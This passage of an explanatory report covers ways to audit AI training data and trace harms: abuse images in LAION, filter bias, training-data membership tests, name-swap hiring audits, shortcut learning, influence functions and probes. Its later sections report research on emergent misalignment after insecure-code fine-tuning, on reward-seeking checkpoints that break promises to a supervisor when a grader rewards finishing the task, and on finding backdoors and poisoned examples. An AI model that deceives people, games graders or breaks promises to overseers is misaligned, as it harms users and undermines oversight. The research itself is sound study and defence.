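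LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it in December 2023. According to LAION (2024), it then compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from two child-protection organisations and more from Thiel, removed 2,236 matching links, and released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion links in August 2024. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But the limit covers only files on the lists. The check can miss altered copies, because the hashes LAION used change when someone resizes or re-saves an image, and it can't detect images that nobody has reported.

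Developers still find child sexual abuse material in training data. In 2025, Amazon found hundreds of thousands of suspected items in AI training data, reported them and removed them before training, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026). Child safety officials said that Amazon had not told them where the items came from, which could make it harder to find perpetrators and protect victims. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, adds that all of Amazon's reports were matches to known images of real victims, although press coverage had given the impression that AI had generated them.

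### What else a filter removes

Matching links against known files removes little besides the targeted material. LAION also applied a broader filter, which removed about 65 million links that a classifier had scored as very likely unsafe and whose text contained suspicious keywords. That was roughly 29,000 links for every one that matched a known file. The loss was only about 1% of the dataset's 5.8 billion links, but filters this broad may remove some groups' text or images more than others'.

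Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) measured this in *What Are They Filtering Out?* by applying seven filters to English web pages that mention real people. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes minorities such as African Americans. The table gives the percentage of mentions that three of the filters removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
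|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The first two filters affect women most, which is what the researchers conclude about filtering in general. But the third, which developers use to select well-written text, removes far more and affects men most. By these figures, the word list would lower women's share of all mentions only from 21.5 to 21.2 percent, while the similarity filter would raise it to about 25 percent.

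The effect may be greater for smaller groups. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The list of sexual words flagged 77 percent of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 49 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61 and 47 percent. Because the comparison included only sentences already flagged by some filter, these rates do not show how much of all text about transgender people the list would remove.

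Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged, including a description of a drag queen in a story. The sample was chosen to include many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary web text could be quite different. All four filters also let through 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning.

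### Telling kinds of data bias apart

Checking individual items does not show whether a model has enough data on a group, or whether a label means the same thing for everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes AEquity, a method that estimates how easily a model can learn each group's data.

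It relies on an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The more varied the records are, the more examples the network needs before its errors level off. AEquity trains the network on samples of increasing size, fits a curve to the errors, and uses the curvature to estimate the number of examples needed. It reports this number as a base-2 logarithm, so one extra point means twice as many examples. The auditor calculates the value for each group separately and for both together, and interprets it as follows:

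- *Label bias*: the two groups' values differ for people with the same label. The label may pick out different kinds of people in each group, so the auditor should try another one.
- *Sampling bias*: the combined data are no harder to learn than the larger group's data alone. One group is simply underrepresented, and collecting equal numbers should help.
- *Complexity bias*: combining the groups makes the data harder to learn. The disadvantaged group varies in ways that the other does not, so new data should come mainly from that group.

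The researchers tested AEquity on predicting health costs, using a sample of 1,024 patients balanced by race. Among patients at high risk by total cost, the values for Black and white patients differed by 0.47, which means that one group needed about 1.4 times as many examples. With chronic conditions as the label, the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from −0.04 to 0.16, which includes zero. AEquity therefore identified chronic conditions as the better label, using only 3 percent of the data. The same label had selected the most Black patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment. But the researchers knew the answer in advance and had a better label ready to compare. A small difference shows only that the selected patients are about equally varied in both groups, so someone still has to judge whether the label measures medical need.

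Gulamali and colleagues used AEquity to decide whose chest X-rays to add to the training data. They measured performance as the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. The performance gap between Black and white patients narrowed by 29 to 96.5 percent across nine findings, but results for Black patients did not always improve. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), performance for Black patients rose from 0.64 to 0.69. For consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung), it fell from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients and from 0.67 to 0.63 for white patients. With a larger model, AEquity changed the mix of images for five findings, and performance for Black patients rose slightly on three and fell slightly on two.

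A third test, on predicting deaths among participants in a US health survey, is hard to count as support for the method's written procedure. The published values are 7.0 for white people, 6.6 for Black people and 7.0 for both together. Under the procedure, new data should come from the group with the higher value, white people, but the researchers prioritized data from Black people. They report that this reduced the performance gap by up to 80 percent.

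AEquity also cannot identify why a group's data are more complex. For example, it cannot confirm that poor access to care is the reason unless the data record access to care.

### When the training data are secret

All these methods require access to the data, which developers of commercial models rarely give. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers now seldom publish even their filtering code. An outsider can still test whether a particular document was in the training data, because models tend to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, set out a procedure that limits false accusations:

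1. Cut the document into passages. For each passage, obtain from the model the probability of every token given the ones before it, and calculate several scores from these. One score is based on all the tokens, for example, and another only on the least predictable ones.
2. Combine the scores into one, using weights fitted to documents that the auditor knows were or were not in the training data.
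3. Compare the result with *n* passages known to be outside the training data. If *b* of them score at least as high, the passage's p-value is (1 + *b*)/(*n* + 1).
4. Average cot(π*p*) over all the passages to get a score for the document. This function is 0 for a p-value of 0.5, about 32 for 0.01 and about 318 for 0.001, so a few passages with strong evidence can outweigh many with none.
5. Compare the document's score with those of other documents known to be outside the training data, as in step 3, to get a p-value for the whole document.

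The auditor lists suspect documents using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, set so that on average at most 10 percent of the listed documents are listed wrongly. The auditor separately tests whether a whole collection's scores differ from those of outside documents. This involves shuffling documents between the two sets many times and counting how often the difference after shuffling is at least as large as the real one.

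Niu and colleagues tested this on open models whose training data they knew. The table gives the percentage of training documents that the method identified.

| Documents | Training stage | At a 1 percent false positive rate | On the list, when half the collection was in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Pretraining | 15.6 | Under 10 |
| Synthetic web text | Fine-tuning | 15.2 | Under 33 |
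| Medical questions and answers | Fine-tuning | 53.5 | About 75 |

Whole collections were much easier to detect. With 100 scientific papers, 50 of them from the training data, the collection test detected the difference in practically every trial, while the list included fewer than five of the 50. A publisher could therefore have strong evidence that a developer used its papers but be unable to prove it for most individual papers.

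The limits on false accusations hold only if the comparison documents resemble the suspect ones in every way that affects the scores, except whether the model was trained on them. When the researchers put too many long answers in the medical comparison set, the share of false accusations exceeded 10 percent in collections with few training documents. Differences in publication date can cause the same problem. In another test, the researchers treated books published by 2021 as training data and books from 2023 as outside it, so some of the apparent success could come from detecting a book's age.

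The method also needs token probabilities, which a chatbot that returns only text does not provide. To test for fine-tuning data, the auditor needs access to the original model as well.

### From bad data to bad output

Proving that a document is in a training set does not show that it caused a harmful output. Thiel wanted to know what part abuse images had played in training image generators, but matching can establish only that the dataset contained links to them. An audit that finds nothing harmful does not rule out a fault in the data either, because training on harmless-looking examples can produce harmful behaviour.

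*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence linking a dataset's contents to a model's behaviour. The researchers used classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in LAION-400M, an earlier LAION dataset. On a sample of 648 images, the race classifier agreed with human annotators nearly as often as the annotators agreed with each other. Men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected.

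The researchers then counted how often men and women appeared in images whose captions mentioned particular categories. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60 to 70 percent of the gender bias in models trained on the data, including Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The data therefore probably contributed to the bias, but this result is a correlation, and images of men and women may differ in ways the counts do not capture, such as clothing or setting. A stronger test would change the counts, retrain the model and measure the bias again.

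Cleaning a dataset also does not change models that developers have already trained on it. When LAION released its cleaned dataset, Thiel called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. That week, the company Runway removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from a public repository, about eight months after LAION had withdrawn the data.

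## Experiments on inputs and on training

Researchers can run an experiment to test whether a correlation, like the one between LAION-400M's contents and the gender bias of image models, is causal. They change one thing and keep everything else the same. If the result changes by more than chance would produce, the thing they changed is the cause.

Applicants from the debt adviser's town differ from other applicants in several ways at once, so comparing refusal rates cannot show which difference matters. An investigator with access to the bank's model could submit the same application twice, changing only the town. Medical researchers cannot do the equivalent and have to compare groups of patients, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it.

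Changing only the town in a loan application tests whether the town itself affects the score. If the model does not use the town as an input but refuses people because they have little savings, both versions of the application get the same score, and the town's residents still go without loans. If the scores do differ, the investigator still has to experiment on the training to find out how the model came to treat the town that way.

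### The same CV under two names

Social scientists developed paired tests to detect discrimination by people. They sent pairs of trained testers, matched on everything except a trait such as race, to apply for the same job or flat. Critics objected that two people never match completely, so employers may have reacted to some other difference in appearance. Written applications reduce this problem. In a 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got about 50 percent more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

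Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this kind of test on fourteen language models. They took 6,006 real American job advertisements and created four pairs of fictitious candidates for each, 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. The researchers gave each model one candidate at a time and told it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

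The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. The white name got the "yes" in 953 of these and the Black name in 443, so the gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. A field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs should split about evenly, and 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above an even split. But a single pair can prove little, since the Black name got the "yes" in 443 pairs. An applicant who is rejected under one name and accepted under another may have found only that the model is erratic.

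None of the thirteen models from 2024 or later significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names even after a Bonferroni correction, by between 0.6 and 3.0 points. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how developers train models reversed the bias. The experiment is good evidence that names influenced the answers, because the researchers changed the names. It did not test whether changes in training caused the reversal, and only one of the models dates from 2023.

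### What else a name changes

A name can suggest social class or a foreign background as well as race, so a model that marks down certain names may be responding to presumed poverty. This ambiguity hardly affects detection of the harm, since people with those names lose the interview either way, but it leaves the cause uncertain. Using a different signal of the same group may also change the results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed the answers in only partly overlapping ways. Even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the signal used.

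The form of the question also matters. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients. The models had to rate one person, make a yes-or-no decision or rank four people. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

When the four people differed only in names that signalled different races, the models ranked them as equal every time and, when asked, usually described the request as a bias test. They also ranked everyone as equal when the only difference was a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties need not mean that the models had recognised a test and concealed a preference. Because ties cannot reveal a preference, the researchers also spread the names across applications of varying quality. Without being asked, the models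 described only 2 percent of these requests as bias tests. In these rankings, being first on the list raised a candidate by 0.11 places, about twice the largest difference between groups, though both estimates are imprecise.

Vohra and Ravikiran also caught a mistake of their own. New wording for the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black candidates by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that part of the test happened to be on weaker applications. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

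For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the five models' combined racial gap was 0.2 percentage points, and the 95 percent interval excludes gaps much above half a point. Several of the recent models that Gao and colleagues tested had larger gaps. The two studies used different candidates and instructions and had only one model in common, so each result could be correct for the models tested.

### Models that seemed to detect COVID-19

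Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that neural networks could accurately detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built models in the same way to find out what the models learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2020; published in a journal in 2021). The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific publications and from various websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the lettering on the images, therefore perfectly separated the X-rays with COVID-19 from those without.

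The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. This suggested that the models had learned to recognise the source, but DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations. Complex networks might be especially prone to such errors, so the researchers tried simpler models, which did no better. Published X-rays might show more obvious disease than ordinary ones, so they also tried counting the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

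They then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's output. These often included the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. To test whether the letters mattered, the researchers swapped them between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the sick one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the sick patient's score as much, and only four raised the healthy patient's score more. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show that the letters can decide the result but not how often they do.

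Testing at another hospital would not have revealed every shortcut, because neural networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well in images from new hospitals. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a model can score well at both partly by recognising men. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that doctors had probably used such models rarely or never, so the experiment exposed the fault before it could do much harm.

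Researchers can now use image generators to make these edits. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds signs of a disease to a real X-ray while leaving the rest of the image unchanged. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) reports that edited images reveal shortcuts that don't show up in accuracy figures when the test data have the same bias as the training data. But if the generator also alters something else in the image, that could be what changes the model's output.

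### Removing data and training again

Editing an image shows what a finished model responds to. To find out what produced the response, researchers train the model again with one thing changed, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they kept the same patients and replaced the label. An experiment that removes one component is an ablation. In the bank's case, it might go like this:

1. Train the model again without the 400 loans from the branch with the two-day rule.
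2. Train it again without 400 loans chosen at random from other branches, because losing any data can change a model.
3. Repeat both steps with several random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the examples.
4. Compare how many people from the town each version refuses.

Suppose the original model refuses 30 percent of these applications. Versions trained without the branch's loans refuse 22 percent on average, versions trained without a random set of loans refuse 29 percent, and changing the random seed shifts these figures by about a percentage point. The branch's records then account for about 7 percentage points of the refusal rate, the difference between 29 and 22. If two faults interact, removing them one at a time can be misleading.

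Retraining a loan model is cheap, but training a large language model from scratch can cost many millions of dollars, so researchers have developed cheaper ways to estimate what retraining would show. They can also run experiments by fine-tuning copies of a finished model on small datasets that differ in one respect.

### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for Python code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. An auditor who searched the fine-tuning data for such content would have found none. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*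 and used two control datasets to narrow down its cause.

| Dataset | The user asks for | The reply contains | Broadly harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Code | Insecure code | Yes |
| Secure | The same code | Secure code | No |
| Educational | Insecure code, for a legitimate purpose | The same insecure code | No |

The secure dataset ruled out the possibility that fine-tuning on these coding requests alone undid a model's safety training. The educational dataset had the same replies as the insecure one, so it ruled out insecure code alone as the cause. The remaining explanation was that the model had been trained to give insecure code to users who had not asked for it. Betley and colleagues proposed that the model learned malicious intent from these examples, whereas the same code was innocent when users requested it for a legitimate purpose. The controls are consistent with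 that proposal but do not test intent directly.

Later work has weakened the evidence from the educational dataset. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, GPT-4.1, on it and got almost no harmful answers to plain questions. When they surrounded the questions with sentences about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1 percent of the answers were harmful. Models fine-tuned on secure code stayed near zero either way, and GPT-4o fine-tuned on the educational dataset reached only 0.3 percent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) could not rank its insecure and educational versions by misalignment, and describes the control as "a graded quantity, not a floor". A legitimate purpose therefore seems to reduce the effect or confine it to certain prompts, without always preventing it.

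Diluting the bad data can hide the effect in a similar way. When GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent ordinary helpful conversations, it gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of plain questions, but to 22.3 percent when told to format its answer as Python code. An investigator who asked only plain questions could judge a model safe when it is dangerous for programmers.

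It is also unclear which models are susceptible. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and tested twelve open models, each time comparing fine-tuning on insecure code with fine-tuning on secure code. Only two of the open models showed the effect with both random seeds. These had 235 and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the effect was generally stronger in larger models. It also tended to appear late in fine-tuning, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code, so stopping early often prevented it.

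*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found no clear relationship between a model's size and how much it changed, across eight open models and thirteen datasets. A model with 14 billion parameters changed most, and one with 27 billion hardly changed. The two findings may be compatible, because none of the eight models had more than 70 billion parameters and the datasets covered many subjects besides code. But *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the original study found a pronounced effect in a model with 32 billion parameters, so size cannot be the whole explanation.

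A control dataset has to match the original even in features that seem irrelevant, because accidental differences between datasets have produced some results. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few examples of good behavior seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but the researchers later traced most of this recovery to a difference in response length.

### Opposite beliefs about a grader

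During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do whatever it expects the automated grader to reward, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Ordinary tests rarely detect it, because a reward-seeking model and a model that serves its users behave identically whenever the grader rewards what users want.

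The researchers therefore changed what models believed about the grader, where believing a claim means acting as if it were true. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers that described, for example, a grader that rewards double quotation marks in code. The documents never described how any AI model behaves, so the models had no behaviour to copy. Putting the claim in the prompt would have been simpler, but a model might have disbelieved it or recognised that it was being tested.

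If a model is taught only that the grader prefers double quotation marks, and it starts using them, the result is ambiguous. The model may be trying to satisfy the grader, or it may have inferred that users prefer them too and be trying to satisfy the users. Højmark and colleagues saw such inferences in early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, and then gave it documents in which European law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style.

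To separate the two motives, researchers trained two copies of the model with opposite beliefs. The belief in copy A is that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and the belief in copy B is the reverse.

| The model follows | Copy A uses | Copy B uses |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | Double | Single |
| The users | Single | Double |
| Neither | Its usual style | Its usual style |

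The basic measure is the rate of double quotation marks in copy A minus the rate in copy B. A positive number means the model's output follows the grader's preference. If the documents only made double quotation marks more familiar, both copies should use them more, and the subtraction would largely cancel the effect.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model without safety training. The model became more likely to side with the grader during the run, while its handling of conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in percent. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership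 preferred the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than it had before fine-tuning, probably because they drew attention to honesty. A researcher who compared only one copy with the original could have mistaken this for an effect of the grader's preference. Comparing the two copies with each other avoids that mistake. By this measure, the late checkpoint's honesty depended far more than the early checkpoint's on what it believed the grader rewarded.

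The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly, which the researchers attribute mainly to that model's weak training. A finding of no reward-seeking would be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run.

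### Cost, small models and artificial prompts

Højmark and colleagues needed 36 fine-tuned copies of each of their four checkpoints, 144 in total, to cover three coding styles, six pairs of parties and both directions. Domingues and colleagues had 104 combinations of model and dataset and could run only one seed for each, so their margins of error exclude variation between training runs, which can be considerable. In Schreiber and Goldstein's tests, a 70-billion-parameter model showed a significant effect with one seed but not with the other.

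Researchers also tend to use small models to save money, and the conflicting results on size make it risky to extend their findings to large commercial models. If an 8-billion-parameter model remains harmless after fine-tuning on insecure code, that is only weak evidence that a model fifty times larger would too.

The prompts in these experiments also often differ from real use. A recruiter is unlikely to ask a chatbot for a single word about each candidate, and Højmark and colleagues mostly used short programming tasks. The choice of questions can also inflate a result. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original emergent misalignment study reported harmful answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions its researchers had picked for their interesting results, but only 6 percent of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

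A well-controlled experiment shows what a change can do, but a particular case may have a different cause. Fine-tuning on insecure code can make a chatbot recommend violence, but a commercial chatbot that recommends violence may do so for another reason. To show that a particular dataset was responsible, an investigator would need to retrain the chatbot without it and find that the behaviour disappears. Usually only the developer has the data and computing power to do this.

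## Tracing behaviour to training examples and internal features

If investigators suspect that a particular dataset caused a harm, they can remove it and retrain the model. But when a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice, they may not know which data to suspect. They can then use training-data attribution to try to estimate how much each training example contributed to the answer, and which examples, if removed, would have changed it.

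The obvious way to find which training examples caused a behaviour is to retrain the model without each example in turn. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) notes that for a language model this takes a full pretraining run for each of billions of examples. Its test of a single passage required two runs that were bit-for-bit identical until one was trained on the passage. Fifty steps later, that run predicted the passage better than the other for all eight random seeds. Even spot checks take a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces how models learn grammar, needed about 5,700 GPU hours to check its attributions by retraining.

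### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They come from statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017. Let θ stand for a model's parameters and *L*(*z*, θ) for its loss on an example *z*, a number that is high when the model does badly on that example. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over all *n* examples. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the formula by giving one example *z* a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises

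(1/*n*) × Σ *L*(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε × *L*(*z*, θ)

1. At the lowest point, the gradient of this expression is zero. A gradient, written ∇, lists how steeply a quantity rises as each parameter increases.
2. Extra weight on *z* adds ε∇*L*(*z*) to the gradient, so the lowest point moves. How far it moves depends on the Hessian *H*, a table of how quickly the gradient of the average loss changes as the parameters change. In a steep valley the lowest point hardly moves, and in a flat one it moves a long way. Requiring the gradient to be zero again gives dθ/dε = −*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*).
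3. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the output's loss gives the effect on the output:

influence of *z* = −∇*L*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

Removing *z* takes away a weight of 1/*n*, so the predicted change in the output's loss is −1/*n* times the influence.

Suppose the bank's model has a single parameter, θ, and predicts that every borrower will pay θ days late. The loss is the squared error. Ten past borrowers paid 4 days late on average, so training sets θ to 4. A new borrower then pays on time, which gives a loss of 4² = 16. One of the ten had paid 13 days late, and the bank wants to know how much that record contributed to the error.

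- The gradient of the new borrower's loss is 2 × (4 − 0) = 8.
- The Hessian of a squared error is 2, so *H*⁻¹ is ½.
- The gradient of the late borrower's loss is 2 × (4 − 13) = −18.

The influence is −8 × ½ × (−18) = 72, so removing one of the ten records should lower the loss by 72/10 = 7.2, from 16 to 8.8. Retraining without the record gives a loss of 9, because the other nine borrowers paid 3 days late on average. The estimate is slightly off because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight, and removing one record in ten is a larger change.

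To trace a chatbot's harmful answer, the investigator calculates the loss on that answer, which is low when the model is likely to give it. Training examples with a strongly negative influence on this loss made the answer more likely.

A model with 7 billion parameters has a Hessian with 49 quintillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer of the network separately. The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it, which is generally untrue of neural networks.

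An example can also score highly because it shares some other feature with the output, one that merely tends to occur alongside the feature the investigator cares about, as *Under the Influence* (2026) notes. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with a query, beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others.

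### Probes and internal features

Some researchers therefore look for concepts inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. If an investigator collects the activations for a thousand cruel answers and a thousand kind ones, a simple formula called a *probe* can often tell the two sets apart. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means the text resembles the cruel answers. The list of weights is also called a direction.

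A probe requires researchers to choose a concept in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* instead produces a long list of candidate concepts, called features, and represents any activations as a combination of a few of them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) studied refusals using a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features, about 40 of which were active for each token. The labels can be misleading. One feature responded to requests for conspiracy theories among harmful prompts, but to requests for email subject lines among harmless ones.

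A feature can also accompany a behaviour without causing it. Researchers check by *steering* the model, which means strengthening or weakening the feature while the model writes. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues examined four open models before and after the kind of fine-tuning that makes models broadly harmful. Fine-tuning had strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

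The researchers then ranked a million web documents by their connection to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The steering is good evidence that the features affect the answers. The ranking is weaker evidence that the model learned the features from these stories, and *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) describes the link as a correlation. A text about a villain would activate a villain feature even if the model had learned the feature from other texts.

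### Attributing a concept instead of an answer

Kowal and colleagues' method, Concept Influence, keeps the influence formula but replaces the gradient of one answer's loss with the gradient of a concept's activation. The concept can be a probe direction, such as one for "evil", or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. The ranking of training examples then depends less on the wording of a particular answer. In one case, a fine-tuned model recommended taking revenge with a black-market weapon and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions returned training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence returned examples about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

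The researchers tested the method on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned a model on the mixture, ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Another language model then scored the retrained model for "evil" from 0 to 100. They compared Concept Influence with ordinary influence functions and two methods that require less computation. *Vector Filter* measures only how strongly each training response activates the concept. *Projection Difference* subtracts from that measurement how strongly the model's own response to the same prompt activates the concept, since a model has little to learn from text it would have written anyway.

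Removing the top-ranked examples generally made the models much less evil, while removing the bottom-ranked ones made them more evil, so the drop was not just the result of having less data. Models trained only on the top 10 to 20 percent could be considerably more evil than models trained on everything. With insecure code, the score rose from about 1 to about 10. For the evil trait in the main model, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics problems, which do not look evil. For the sycophancy trait, Projection Difference did best on two of the datasets.

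Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions each took nearly 20 minutes to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time needed to approximate the Hessian, while Vector Filter took 57 seconds. Vector Filter also performed best on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations with about 2 to 3 percent toxic content. Fine-tuning on all the English conversations raised a model's evil score from 0.5 to 2.3 and its instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Fine-tuning on the 5 percent that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of only 0.8.

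### Planted examples and real ones

Representation gradient tracing also works with activations instead of parameters. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give every example a two-part signature. The first part is the model's activations at the end of the prompt, which summarise the request. The second is the gradient with respect to the activations at the first token of the response, which shows how those activations would have to change to produce that response. The method ranks training examples by how closely their signatures match that of the harmful output. It can also score individual words within an example.

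To test it, the researchers mixed a small number of harmful examples into ordinary fine-tuning data and checked how many of the 100 top-ranked examples were harmful. For Llama 2, an average of over 99 percent were, compared with 42.5 percent for LESS, the best of the earlier methods, and under 6 percent for influence functions. The results were similar for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

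These results show that the method is very good at finding planted examples, which is useful if someone has poisoned a dataset. Tracing a harm with a less obvious origin is a harder test, because planted examples tend to resemble each other and the output they cause. A method that only measures resemblance will therefore do well at finding them.

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, investigated a fault that nobody had planted. The fault was in OLMo 2, an open model with published checkpoints and training data. In one stage of its training, the model was given an accepted and a rejected response to each prompt and learned to prefer the accepted one. Afterwards, it complied with harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only if they came with an instruction about format, such as a limit of 50 words.

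1. The researchers collected 150 such requests. For each, they subtracted the activations for the old refusal from those for the new, harmful response. The average difference served as the probe.
2. For each of the 378,000 training examples, they subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
3. They ranked the examples by how closely this difference matched the probe.
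4. They removed the top 30,000 examples, about 8 percent, and repeated the training stage.

Harmful responses fell by 63 percent, more than with two rival rankings or with random removal. In many of the top examples, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused, so the labels seemed to be reversed. Swapping them reduced harmful responses by 78 percent. Twenty language models had written the responses, and removing the data from the worst four reduced the harm by 84 percent. Applying the finished probe to the dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for having another language model read everything. Both alternatives did better than the probe when the researchers removed only a small number of examples.

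This is close to a full diagnosis. It links a behaviour to a plausible fault in the labels, and retraining shows that the data mattered. It was possible only because the developers had published the data and the checkpoints from before and after the change.

### When the model writes its own training data

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the model's own outputs, called rollouts, and their rewards. Nautiyal built a test called BehaviorTrace to find out whether attribution works in this setting. The planted behaviour was to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". A short round of fine-tuning introduced the association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement learning steps, a random half of the rollouts could earn a large bonus for containing "QZXBT". The attribution methods had to identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

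As a control, Nautiyal ranked training steps by gradient size, without any information about the behaviour. The table gives the percentage of top-ranked rollouts that had received the bonus, for three runs that differed only in random seed.
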